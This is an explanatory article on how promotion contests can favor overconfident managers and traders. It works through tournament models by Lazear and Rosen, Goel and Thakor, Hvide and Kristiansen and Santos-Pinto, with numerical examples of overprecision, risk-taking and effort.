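# How promotion contests select overconfident leaders and traders

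## What overconfidence is and how a promotion contest works

Overconfidence means overestimating one's ability, one's standing relative to others or the accuracy of one's judgments. Psychologists measure it with quizzes and forecasts, and economists have used it to explain heavy share trading, ill-judged mergers and the failure of new businesses. Many organizations fill senior posts through a promotion contest, in which they choose the candidate with the best results. Some economists argue that these contests favor people who underestimate their risks. Such people make riskier choices, which produce more extreme results, good and bad, and those with extremely good results win. If these economists are right, a company can end up with an overconfident chief executive even though nobody wanted one and the board chose sensibly.

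### Three errors under one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking one's own ability or performance is better than it is, as when a runner expects to finish a marathon in four hours and takes four and three quarters. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does, as when a driver of average skill thinks she is among the best tenth in her town. Overprecision is being too sure of one's forecasts or information. For example, a traveler is certain that the drive to the airport takes 45 to 55 minutes, when it takes anything from 30 to 70. Her average guess is accurate, but she underestimates how much the time varies and so misjudges her risk of missing the plane.

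All of these need a benchmark. Someone who expects to win and then wins was confident, not overconfident. The reference-work entry *Overconfidence* makes this distinction and also distinguishes overconfidence from optimism.

A person can make one of these errors without the others, or even while making the opposite of another. Moore and Healy had 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 ten-question quizzes and guess both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

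Limited information can explain this without vanity. People know little about how they did and even less about how others did, so both guesses stay near what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. Someone who expected a 5 and got a 1 might guess 2 for herself and 3 for everyone else, overestimating her score while underplacing herself. In Moore and Healy's model, a score is the sum of how easy the quiz is and how well the person does on it compared with others. A person who expected a score of *m* and learns that she got *x* should guess β*m* + (1 − β)*x* for somebody else, where β is the share of the expected variation in scores that comes from differences between people. The larger β is, the less she can infer about others from her own score.

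Overprecision followed neither pattern. Participants' answers implied score ranges that they were about 90% confident were right, but those ranges contained the true score 73% of the time. Confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and Moore and Healy's theory does not explain why.

The distinction matters for promotion because the argument depends mainly on overprecision, which makes people see less risk than there is. Evidence that executives rank themselves above their peers bears on a different error, which researchers can easily diagnose by mistake. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have argued that more than half of a group can rationally believe that they belong to its better half. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reviews the dispute. Suppose half the drivers in a town are good and never crash,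 while each of the bad ones has an even chance of crashing in a given year. After a year, 75 of every 100 drivers have a clean record. Fifty of those 75 are good, so each of the 75 is right to put the odds that she is a good driver at two to one. Three quarters of the drivers now reasonably believe that they are probably in the better half. Researchers call this apparent, as opposed to true, overconfidence.

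### Calibration

A direct test of overprecision is to ask a forecaster for a hundred forecasts of next quarter's sales, across many products and quarters, each given as a range that she is 80% sure will contain the actual figure. If about 80 of the ranges contain it, she is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often she is right. If only 50 do, she is overprecise. One miss doesn't show overprecision, because a calibrated forecaster misses one time in five. A forecaster who knows very little can still be calibrated if she gives very wide ranges.

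The gap between 80% and 50% leads to a larger error in judging rare outcomes. Suppose sales scatter around her central guess in a bell-shaped curve. A range that catches 80% of outcomes must extend 1.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) on either side of her guess, while a range that catches half of them extends only 0.67. She is therefore acting as though the spread were about 53% of its true size. A bad outcome to which she gives one chance in 44 really has about one chance in seven. A manager who judges her projects this way will accept some that she would refuse if she judged the risk correctly.

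### The promotion contest

Economists call a promotion contest a tournament. Their standard account, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), was partly meant to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills do not. In this account, the president's salary is a prize. It may exceed what he is worth as president because its purpose is to make him and everyone else work for it while they are still in junior posts.

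In the simplest version two workers compete. Worker *j* produces

*q*ⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ,

where μⱼ is the skill that the worker has chosen to build up, at a cost *C*(μⱼ) that rises ever more steeply, and εⱼ is luck, which averages zero and which nobody controls. The employer fixes two payments in advance, *W*₁ for the winner and *W*₂ for the loser, and the higher output takes *W*₁. Winning by a hair pays as much as winning by a mile. Each worker goes on investing in skill until a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens where

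*C*′(μ) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0).

Here *g*(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be nearly equal, and so how often a small edge in skill would decide the contest. Workers invest more when the gap in pay is bigger and less when luck plays a bigger role. Two identical workers invest the same amount, so luck alone decides who wins.

Paying by rank has practical advantages. Finding out who did better may cost an employer less than measuring how well each person did, and a bad year for the whole firm doesn't distort the comparison because it affects all the candidates. But the employer sees only output, and cannot tell how much of it came from skill and how much from luck. Lazear and Rosen also count as luck any hidden ability that shows itself slowly over a career. When luck includes such ability, winning is evidence of ability, and a firm can use the contest to choose people as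 well as to motivate them. The argument about overconfidence depends on firms using contests to choose people.

Lazear and Rosen's 1981 model assumes that workers choose their skill but not the spread of their luck, which is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that candidates can pick safe or risky projects without the judge seeing which. A brilliant result may then come from a brilliant candidate or from an ordinary one whose risky project succeeded, and the judge cannot tell which from the ranking. Lazear and Rosen remark in a footnote that risk-averse workers tend to favor overly cautious strategies. A worker who underestimated the risk would be less cautious and would produce more of the results that top a ranking.

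### The argument, link by link

Goel and Thakor (2008) gave the best-known formal version of this reasoning in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*. The reasoning has several steps, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

For a promotion contest to favor overconfident people, they must take more risk than others. Overprecision leads to more risk-taking because someone who sees half the true spread of outcomes thinks a risky project is safer than it is. The effect of overestimation is less clear, since a manager who overestimates her skill may expect better results from safe projects too. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on biased executives, point out that any trait that changes how managers deal with project risk would have similar effects on who gets promoted. A contest might therefore promote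 people who like taking risks but judge the odds accurately.

Taking more risk must also improve a candidate's chance of winning, and it does not always do so. If two rivals have the same average result and symmetrical luck, each wins half the time, even if one's results vary more. Wider variation starts to help when many candidates compete for few posts, but even then a risky project may not help if its average result is poor enough.

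If both of these conditions hold, the people chosen should be more overconfident than the pool they came from, an increase called the selection effect. If 25 of 100 candidates are overconfident, and so are 4 of the 10 promoted, the share rises from 25% to 40%. Guenzel and Malmendier add that the same mechanism could work at every level of promotion, making biases more common toward the top. As an illustration, if overconfident candidates won promotion at twice the rate of the others each time, a share of 25% would become 40% after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three. However, their advantage might not last once most of the remaining rivals were also overconfident.

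Finally, the argument requires that selection be the reason leaders are more overconfident. A survey that found chief executives more overconfident than their subordinates would fit this argument and three other explanations equally well.

### Three rival explanations

One rival explanation is self-selection. A person who overplaces himself overestimates his chance of winning, so he applies for a promotion that a calibrated colleague would not seek. Even if the board then chose the winner by lot, the company's leaders would still be more overconfident, on average, than its workforce. Guenzel and Malmendier describe a related sorting between firms, in which overconfident managers prefer fast-growing companies because these can offer pay that rises steeply with success.

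Another explanation is that success makes people overconfident. In the model from *Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001), a trader starts out not knowing his own ability, infers it from his successes and failures, and takes too much credit for the successes. His expected overconfidence grows early in his career and fades later as he gets a more accurate view of his ability from experience. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2025) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which investors judge their skill by their realized gains and losses and neglect the rest of the portfolio. Those who sell their winners and keep their losers, a habit known as the disposition effect, build up a realized record that overstates their skill.

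Firms may also hire overconfident people on purpose. A risk-averse manager may invest less than shareholders want, and some overconfidence can correct this. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) gives a different reason, based on overprecision. A manager may be reluctant to give subordinates low rewards even when they perform poorly. One who puts too much faith in signs of poor performance will respond to them more strongly, so his superiors may prefer him to a calibrated manager. Guenzel and Malmendier also raise the possibility that board members simply pick candidates who share their own biases.

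| Explanation | When the difference arises | What data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by contest | When the judge picks the best result | Future winners are more overconfident than future losers beforehand, but not among candidates with equal results |
| Self-selection | When people decide whether to enter | Entrants are more overconfident than those who stay out; winners and losers do not differ |
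| Learning from success | After good results | Winners and losers start out alike, and the winners become more overconfident |
| Deliberate hiring | When the judge picks the person | Future winners are more overconfident beforehand, even among candidates with equal results |

The most useful measure of overconfidence would therefore be one taken before the promotion, from losers as well as winners. Even this measure can mislead if researchers take it too late. Three good years may make a candidate overconfident and also win her the post. Winners would then look more overconfident beforehand even if the contest had never favored overconfidence. It is safest to measure overconfidence before the candidates produce the results that the judge compares. More than one explanation can also be true of the same company, and the question is then how much each contributes.

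No single method supplies all the evidence needed. A model can show under which assumptions a contest favors overconfident people, but not whether real firms meet them. In a laboratory, researchers can measure beliefs beforehand, assign people to contests at random and follow the losers, but the stakes are small and the careers very short. They must also interpret choices carefully. Protte explains that a participant who would rather bet on her own test score than on a die may simply like being in control, and one who prefers the die may dislike not knowing how good her rivals are. Company records cover real careers and large sums but seldom anyone's beliefs, so researchers infer overconfidence from conduct, often from executives' keeping stock options when exercising them would have paid better. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, used personality assessments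 to find out what that measure captures. It is also hard to find out what the board knew, and Banerjee, Dai and colleagues note that boards lack full information even about internal candidates. Researchers can test calibration directly by surveying managers for ranges and comparing these with what happened, but a survey of sitting executives leaves out everyone who competed for the post and lost.

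## Models in which rivals choose how much risk to take

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers could not change how much luck affected their results. In their 2008 model, Goel and Thakor let managers choose the risk of their projects and assumed that the board cared only about the firm's value when deciding whom to promote. They defined overconfidence as overprecision, meaning that a manager thinks his project is less risky than it is. They found that an overconfident manager has a better chance of becoming chief executive than a rational one, although he sometimes makes investments that destroy value.

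### Goel and Thakor's promotion model

Several managers compete for the top post. Each has some ability, which the board cannot observe, and each picks a project. In simple notation the project pays

*x* = *A* + *R*ε,

where *A* is the manager's ability, ε is luck, which averages zero, and *R* is the risk he has chosen. The board sees the payoff *x* and nothing else, and it promotes whoever has the highest.

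A manager who wants the post has a reason to take risks, because only the top result counts and a disaster is no worse for him than a near miss. A model must also include something that limits his risk-taking, such as a dislike of risk. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, tried a model without such a limit, in which results followed a bell curve and rivals could take any amount of risk without penalty. The less able rivals took more and more risk until chance decided the contest.

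Suppose that the best level of risk for a manager is *R**. A calibrated manager takes *R**. An overconfident manager underestimates risk by a factor of *C*, where *C* is greater than 1, so when he aims for *R** he picks a project whose true risk is *CR**. If *C* is 1.5, he takes 50% more risk than his calibrated colleague while believing that he takes the same amount. In Lemma 1 and Propositions 1 to 3, Goel and Thakor derive how this affects the managers' risk, the board's decision and the kind of person who wins.

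Taking more risk doesn't help a contestant beat a single rival who is just as good on average, because it makes his wins and losses larger but his wins no more frequent. With two rivals, he must beat the better of their results, which is usually above average, and a wider spread makes him more likely to score that high. If all three results follow bell curves with the same average, and his has a spread of 1.5 against their 1, he wins 37% of the time instead of 33%. Extra risk helps him more when there are more rivals, because the best of many results tends to be further above the average.

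Goel and Thakor give an example with 20 managers. If all of them take the same low risk, each has a 5% chance of promotion. If only one takes high risk, his chance rises to about 25%. This could happen if, for instance, a safe project always pays 100, while a risky one pays 160 a quarter of the time and 80 otherwise, so that both pay 100 on average. If all 20 managers choose the safe project, they tie and the board draws lots, giving each a 5% chance. A lone risk-taker wins outright if his project succeeds, which happens 25% of the time, and loses if it fails.

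If he takes the risk, his chance of winning is 25% however many cautious rivals he has. Against one rival, the risk would cut his chance from 50% to 25%. Against three it would make no difference, and it would improve his chance only against four or more.

The advantage also shrinks as others join him. If five of the 20 take the risky project, at least one of them succeeds 76% of the time. Each risk-taker then has a 15% chance of promotion and each cautious manager 1.6%, so about three quarters of the winners come from a quarter of the candidates. If all 20 take the risk, each has a 5% chance again. The advantage also depends on the size of the extra risk. If results are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for a lone risk-taker and 1 for the other 19, he would win about 12% of the time, still more than double his equal share of 5%.

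### How many people the firm selects

A firm may promote the top few percent of a large intake or keep everyone except the worst fifth, and whether risk helps a candidate depends on which it does. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 managers are overconfident. Results in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of zero, but the spread is 1 for the calibrated managers and 1.5 for the overconfident ones. The firm promotes or keeps every manager whose result is above a fixed threshold.

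| Share of calibrated managers who clear the bar | Calibrated managers who clear it (of 800) | Overconfident managers who clear it (of 200) | Overconfident share of those who clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 | 143 | 18% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 5% | 40 | 27 | 41% |
| 1% | 8 | 12 | 60% |

A bar that 5% of calibrated managers clear is 1.64 of their standard deviations above the average result. It is only 1.10 standard deviations above average for the overconfident managers, so 13.6% of them clear it. At the bar that 1% of calibrated managers clear, the overconfident managers who succeed outnumber the calibrated ones, although they made up only a fifth of the pool. The lowest bar, 0.84 below the average, has the opposite effect, because 29% of the overconfident managers fall short of it and only 20% of the calibrated ones do. Picking a few winners therefore favors risk, while removing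 a few losers penalizes it. A bank does both if it promotes its best trader to run the desk and dismisses its worst ten.

Overconfident managers can keep their advantage at a high bar even if they also choose projects with much lower average payoffs. Their average would have to be lower by 0.82 of a calibrated manager's standard deviation to erase the advantage at the 5% bar, and by 1.16 standard deviations at the 1% bar. A firm with many candidates for each post could therefore keep promoting people whose projects lose it money on average.

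Repeated dismissals make the penalty at the low end larger if managers' luck is independent from year to year. Under that condition, if the 1,000 managers faced the lowest bar in the table five years in a row, the overconfident share would fall from 20% to about 12%. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) review earlier research on evolution and management that contains the same idea, that selection can work against the practice with the best average performance if that performance varies a lot.

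### Judging ability by the best result

A board that wants the ablest manager still has a good reason to promote the one with the best result. Let *a*² be the variance of ability among the candidates and *e*² the variance of luck (variance is the square of the spread). If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a manager's ability, when his result is *x* above the average, is

*x* · *a*² / (*a*² + *e*²).

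If ability and luck vary equally, the board should attribute half of a manager's result to ability and half to luck. Its estimate of ability rises with *x*, so it expects the manager with the top result to make the best chief executive. It would like to discount results that came from risky projects, but it can't see which ones did. Goel and Thakor therefore argue that a board can serve shareholders and still promote overconfident people too often. Their model also implies that moderate overconfidence can raise the value of a firm whose chief executive dislikes risk.

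The formula also shows how much the board would like to discount overconfident managers' results. In the example of 1,000 managers, if ability accounts for half of the variance in calibrated managers' results, *a*² and *e*² are both 0.5. Overconfident managers have the same average ability and the same spread of ability, so luck accounts for 1.75 of their total variance of 2.25. The standard deviation of their luck is therefore 1.32, but they believe it is 0.71, the figure for calibrated managers, which is about 53% of its true size. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome half the time makes roughly the same error. A calibrated manager with a result of 2 has an expected ability of 1.0, while an overconfident manager with the same result has an expected ability of 0.44. The overconfident manager would need a result of 4.5 to look as able to a board that knew his risk.

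Ability and overconfidence were unrelated in this pool, but they become negatively correlated among the people the firm promotes. An overconfident manager can clear a high bar with modest ability and a lot of luck, whereas a calibrated manager, whose luck varies less, usually needs more ability. Among those who clear the 5% bar, average ability is 1.03 for calibrated managers and 0.53 for overconfident ones. A researcher who studied only sitting executives might conclude that overconfidence makes people worse at their jobs, or that weak managers develop it to protect their pride, even though the contest alone would have produced the correlation.

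Promoting the manager with the best result stops being sensible when the differences in risk are large enough. The board doesn't know who is overconfident, so its estimate of ability for any result is an average over both groups, weighted by each group's share of the managers with that result. In the example, expected ability is 0.81 for a result of 2, 0.94 for 3 and 0.96 for 4. It barely rises between 3 and 4 because 93% of the managers with a result of 4 are overconfident. If the overconfident managers' results have a spread of 2 instead of 1.5, expected ability falls as results improve, from 0.73 for a result of 2 to 0.62 for 3 and 0.53 for 4. The board would then do better to promote somebody with a good result than somebody with a spectacular one. This requires severe overprecision, since these managers' 80% ranges would contain the truth only about 37% of the time.

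Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, made the general point that the people with the highest performance may not have the highest expected ability. Whether they do depends on whether skill alone could have produced such an extreme result or whether it required luck. Their argument assumes only that luck can change results a lot, and more for some people than for others, so it holds even if no one is overconfident.

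In a simulated experiment described by the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds that ended in success or failure. Each player started with a randomly drawn level of skill and a level of dependency, meaning how far success in one round raised the chance of success in the next. Players just below the top were often more skilled than those at the very top. A nearly perfect score was evidence of strong dependency, which let a few early successes turn into a long run of successes. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the blog Oikofuge, adds that moderately skilled players are much more common than exceptionally skilled ones, so the luckiest of them take many of the top places. Luck cannot improve the scores of exceptionally skilled players much, because they would have succeeded in most rounds anyway.

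Which firms survive depends on how luck is distributed as well as how much it varies. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, each with either high skill, worth 1, or low skill, worth 0, plus a random amount of luck that never changed. In every period they replaced the worst 10% with new firms, half of which had high skill. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of high-skill firms kept rising. When it followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to its starting level of 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to have high skill than firms that had survived 20.

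A short calculation explains the fall. With normally distributed luck, a result of 2 is 4.5 times as likely to come from a high-skill firm as from a low-skill one, and a result of 5 is 90 times as likely. With the long-tailed curve, the ratio is 2.5 for a result of 2, 1.5 for a result of 5, and almost 1 for a result of 100. A result of 100 is almost entirely due to luck, and one extra unit of skill hardly matters. A mixture of calibrated and overconfident managers produces a milder version of this effect, because the overconfident ones fatten the tails of the results that the board sees.

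In these simulations, removing losers selected badly only because each firm kept its initial luck. A firm needed an extremely lucky draw to survive 100 rounds with it, so many small cuts had the same effect as one very strict cut. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck in every period, the share of high-skill firms rose steadily even with long tails. Careers may resemble either case. Luck lasts, for example, when a manager's early posting to a booming region wins her a bigger budget, and then an even bigger one.

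Judging managers over several years also weakens the advantage of overconfidence, provided their luck is independent from year to year. If the firm in the earlier example judged its 1,000 managers on their average result over ten such years, the variance due to luck would fall to a tenth, and overconfident managers would make up about 26% of those who cleared the 5% bar, down from 41%. The board could also see whose results varied most, which it can't tell from a single result. The promotion model is therefore most persuasive where boards judge candidates on one or two big projects, or on a run of results that all depended on the same gamble.

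Some evidence from real careers suggests that very high rewards are a poor guide to ability. Oikofuge reports a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, who compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at military conscription with their average earnings over 11 years around the age of 40. Scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly 60,000 euros), then leveled off, and dipped slightly among the very highest earners. The curve looks much like the ones from Denrell and Liu's models, but this doesn't show that luck or risk-taking produced it. Family connections could also have produced it, which is consistent with the Swedish study's own argument, and a cognitive test doesn't measure motivation or social skill.

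### Bold forecasts that come true

People can win promotions with forecasts as well as projects. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and compared it with two laboratory experiments and professionals' forecasts to the *Wall Street Journal*.

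Estimating ability from a result is exactly the same problem as forecasting growth from a noisy signal. Suppose next year's growth, measured from its average, has a variance of 1, and a forecaster sees a signal equal to growth plus an error, also with a variance of 1. A calibrated forecaster predicts half of what the signal shows. An overprecise forecaster, who thinks the signal contains no error, predicts all of it. Let a boom be growth of more than 2, which happens in about 2% of years. The calibrated forecaster predicts a boom only if the signal is above 4, while the overprecise one needs a signal above only 2. On average, the overprecise forecaster predicts 64 out of 100 booms and the calibrated one predicts 6.

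False alarms make up 82% of the first forecaster's boom forecasts, compared with 39% of the calibrated forecaster's, and her average squared error over all years is twice as large. Someone who remembers only the booms would still hire her. If the two kinds of forecaster were equally common, the worse kind would make more than nine out of ten correct boom forecasts.

Denrell and Fang's data on professional forecasters fit these models well. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), a Marotta On Money interview about the study, Denrell says that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record. He also discusses the economist Sung Won Sohn, who credited a successful forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding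 periods.

These records are less certain evidence of overprecision. NYU Stern, where Fang teaches, says that people who make extreme calls overreact to signals or rely on gut instinct, while those who use all the available information seldom make such calls because extreme events are so rare. Such overreaction is overprecision about one's information. Yet a perfectly calibrated economist might also publish a wild forecast, because one famous success would help her career more than a string of small errors would harm it, and her public record would look the same as an overprecise forecaster's. In the interview, the researcher says that personality does seem to lead people to make wild predictions in the laboratory, where this career incentive is easier to remove.

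### More rivals and better rivals

In the example of 20 managers, the cautious ones kept playing safe even when this meant losing the job to a risk-taker. Hvide and Kristiansen, whose working paper was published in a journal in 2003, studied what happens when all the candidates adjust their risk-taking to their rivals'. Their candidates are either strong or weak, know which they are, and care only about winning. Of four possible results, playing safe gives a weak candidate the second worst and a strong candidate the second best. Gambling gives either type the best result or the worst. In their main numerical example, the gamble succeeds 20% of the time for weak candidates and 25% for strong ones.

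With two candidates, each equally likely to be strong or weak, neither gambles. A weak candidate who plays safe wins only if his rival is also weak and he wins the tie. His chance of that is 25%, compared with 20% if he gambles. The firm promotes a strong candidate unless both are weak, so it gets a strong one 75% of the time.

Adding a third candidate makes it more likely that at least one is strong, and if everyone still played safe, the firm would choose a strong candidate 87.5% of the time. But a weak candidate who plays safe can now win only if the other two are also weak, which leaves him a one in twelve chance. Weak candidates therefore gamble, and the firm ends up with a strong candidate only 66.5% of the time. (The working paper prints 97/200, or 48.5%, but its own winning probabilities give 133/200.) With an unlimited number of candidates, everyone gambles, only those whose gambles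 succeed stay in the running, and the firm's chance of getting a strong candidate falls to 56%.

Better rivals can have the same effect. With two candidates again, raising the share of strong people in the pool from 50% to 60% lowers a weak candidate's chance of winning by playing safe to 20%, so gambling is now just as good. If the weak candidates gamble, a strong candidate wins 74.4% of the time, slightly less often than with the 50% pool. If they kept playing safe, a strong candidate would win 84% of the time.

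The model behind these results is too simple to justify a firm turning away good applicants. But Hvide and Kristiansen found the same pattern in simulations with bell-shaped results and three levels of ability. The best candidates always played safe, the worst always gambled, and those in the middle switched to gambling once they were likely to face someone better. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) also discusses how large prizes and long odds give weaker competitors in particular a reason to take risks.

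Hvide and Kristiansen's model complicates the argument about overconfidence because its gamblers know the odds exactly. The winner of a hard contest who seems reckless may be a shrewd, mediocre candidate who had nothing to lose. Researchers who infer overconfidence from risky conduct could easily mistake such a candidate for an overconfident one.

Their model also distinguishes overestimating one's ability from overprecision, the error Goel and Thakor's manager makes. Suppose that one of the weak candidates in the three-candidate contest overestimates his ability and thinks he is strong. He therefore plays safe, as strong candidates do, and his chance of winning drops from 22% to 16%.

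Tougher contests could strengthen or weaken the advantage of overprecision. If all managers aim for more risk when they have more rivals, an overconfident manager still overshoots the target by the factor *C*, so the absolute gap in risk grows and luck matters more relative to ability. If risk has a ceiling, because the firm offers only so many risky projects or limits the size of its traders' positions, calibrated managers may reach it too, in which case the overconfident ones lose their advantage. These models all leave out how hard people work. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) considers effort and risk together, and overconfidence about one's ability can change how much effort a contestant thinks is worthwhile.

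## Models in which overconfidence changes effort, or firms seek it out

The managers in Goel and Thakor's model compete by choosing how much risk to take, but many people try to win a promotion by working harder. In *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?*, Santos-Pinto (2022) studies a contest in which two workers choose their effort but cannot change how much luck affects them. One of them overestimates what his effort achieves. Santos-Pinto finds that slight overconfidence improves a worker's chance of winning, while severe overconfidence or any underconfidence reduces it.

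### When effort seems to pay more than it does

The two workers have the same ability and cost of effort. A worker who puts in effort *a* produces *a* + ε, where ε is luck, and the worker with the higher output wins. The overconfident worker believes that he produces λ*a* + ε, with λ greater than 1. If λ is 1.2, he thinks that each hour of work yields 20% more than it does. This is overestimation, and it is also overplacement because he judges his equally able rival correctly. The rival is unbiased and knows that the other worker is overconfident.

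As in Lazear and Rosen's model, each worker adds effort until a little more no longer seems worth its cost. Let *a*₁ be the overconfident worker's effort, *a*₂ his rival's, *V* the value of winning instead of losing, and *c*′ the cost of a little more effort. Then

λ · *g*(λ*a*₁ − *a*₂) · *V* = *c*′(*a*₁) and *g*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) · *V* = *c*′(*a*₂).

Here *g*(*x*) measures how likely the gap between the two workers' luck is to be about *x*. It is largest at zero, so extra effort is most likely to decide a contest between evenly matched rivals.

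Overconfidence, λ, appears twice in the left-hand equation. The λ at the front makes each hour seem more productive, which encourages the worker to put in more effort. The λ inside the brackets makes him think he is ahead, so extra work seems less likely to change the outcome. Similarly, a student who overestimates how much she learns from an evening's revision will study more, unless she becomes so sure of a top mark that another evening seems pointless.

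The table shows solutions to the equations for one case, in which the cost of a little more effort rises in proportion to effort. Efforts are given as multiples of what two unbiased workers would choose, and the gap in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| λ | Biased worker's effort | Rival's effort | Biased worker's chance of winning | Chance he thinks he has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
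| 0.8 (underconfident) | 0.74 | 0.97 | 41% | 35% |
| 1 (unbiased) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 57% | 73% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 53% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 45% | 94% |

A worker who overestimates his productivity by 40% works 15% harder and wins 57% of the time, though he expects to win 73%. A worker who thinks he is three times as productive as he really is feels almost certain to win, so he eases off and usually loses. An underconfident worker thinks effort will do little to help him win, so he works less hard, and his rival can ease off a little too.

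In Proposition 1, Santos-Pinto separates slight from severe overconfidence at the point where more overconfidence starts to reduce effort, and he states that the overconfident worker is more likely to lose beyond it. This threshold is too low, because effort peaks there and must fall some way before it drops below the rival's. In the example, effort peaks when λ is about 1.4, but the overconfident worker remains more likely to win until λ is about 2.3. The general pattern holds, but overconfidence helps over a wider range than he states.

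The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. Suppose a salesman believes he has a fixed head start, such as a few loyal customers who will buy whatever he does. This belief gives him no reason to work more, because it doesn't make an hour of work seem more productive. Santos-Pinto's Proposition 2 shows that this worker is always more likely to lose. In the example, an imagined head start of half a standard deviation of the gap in luck cuts his chance of winning to 47%, and a whole standard deviation cuts it to 41%. So overestimation helps only if the worker thinks his ability makes each hour of work more productive, in which case economists call ability and effort complements.

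Santos-Pinto gives two reasons why his results differ from Goel and Thakor's. In his model, rivals choose effort instead of risk, and the overconfident worker overestimates his productivity instead of underestimating his risk. The number of rivals matters less in this contest, since extra effort helps against a single equal opponent and extra risk does not. The two mechanisms should also produce different patterns in company records. If overconfident people take more risk, they should be unusually common among the worst performers as well as the best. If they work harder, their average results should be better and they should seldom be among the worst.

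An employer may not want to correct slight overconfidence of this kind. In the example, the two workers' combined effort rises from 2 to 2.14 when λ is 1.4, but falls to 1.85 when λ is 3.

### Several rounds of promotion

A chief executive has usually won several promotions. In *Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, Chen and Santos-Pinto (2024) modeled such a series of promotions as a knockout competition with four players, two semifinals and a final. One player overestimates how much his effort improves his chance of winning each match.

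In the final, the overconfident player always works less than an unbiased opponent because he thinks he is ahead. Chen and Santos-Pinto call this tendency to ease off the complacency effect. In the semifinal he may work more, because he overestimates his chance of winning the final and therefore the value of reaching it. They call this the encouragement effect. The overconfident player can be the most likely of the four to win the whole contest, but only if effort affects the outcome strongly enough, the winner's prize is much larger than the runner-up's, and his bias is small.

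For example, suppose the runner-up gets nothing, a player's chances depend fairly strongly on effort (an exponent of 0.8 in the model, where the maximum is 1), and one player overestimates the effect of his effort by 20%. In the model's solution, he values a place in the final about twice as highly as an unbiased player would. He wins 68% of his semifinals and 47% of the finals he reaches. His overall chance of winning is therefore 32%, compared with 25% if all four players were unbiased. If he overestimated the effect of his effort fourfold, his chance would be only 22%.

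This model gives a reason why overconfident people could reach the top even without risky projects or an unobservant board. It also predicts a different pattern from the steady accumulation that Guenzel and Malmendier described. In the example, the overconfident player makes up a quarter of the entrants, 34% of the finalists and 32% of the winners. His share rises in the early round, when he works harder than his opponent, and falls slightly in the last, when his opponent works harder. Chen and Santos-Pinto add that large increases in executive pay make the early rounds especially attractive to overconfident people.

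### When overconfident people avoid risk

The models so far let people choose either risk or effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto's *Less Risk, More Effort* lets two players choose both, first low or high risk and then how hard to work. An overconfident player believes he has a head start in ability.

Two unbiased players both choose high risk. This doesn't change either one's chance of winning, but it makes effort matter less, so both can work less. An overconfident player who thinks he is far enough ahead chooses low risk because he doesn't want bad luck to make him lose his lead. Since effort matters more when luck matters less, he may also work harder.

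In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's numerical example, luck has a standard deviation of 2 for the safe choice and 4 for the risky one. When both players imagine a head start of more than about 0.96, both play safe. Just above that point their effort is about 1.4, nearly double the 0.75 that unbiased players choose. Effort then declines as the imagined head start grows, and falls below 0.75 once the head start exceeds 3.3.

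Against an unbiased rival, the overconfident player works less and is more likely to lose. He takes as much risk as the rival or less. Goel and Thakor's argument starts from the idea that overconfident people take more risk, and that idea depends on overprecision. A survey showing that executives overestimate their ability would therefore not show that they rose by taking more risk, because overestimation could have made them cautious.

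### Promotion with less ability and more practice

In the contests above, effort affects only who wins. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) covers a contest in which effort also builds skill. Two workers have abilities between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows either worker's ability at the start. Output depends on ability multiplied by effort. One worker believes he probably has high ability. In the numerical examples he expects it to be 0.67, when the true average is 0.50, so he overestimates how productive his effort will be.

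The firm knows about his bias. It works out both workers' ability from what they produce and promotes the one who will be more productive from then on, counting both ability and the skill gained through practice. Other employers see only who won the promotion, and bid for both workers on that basis.

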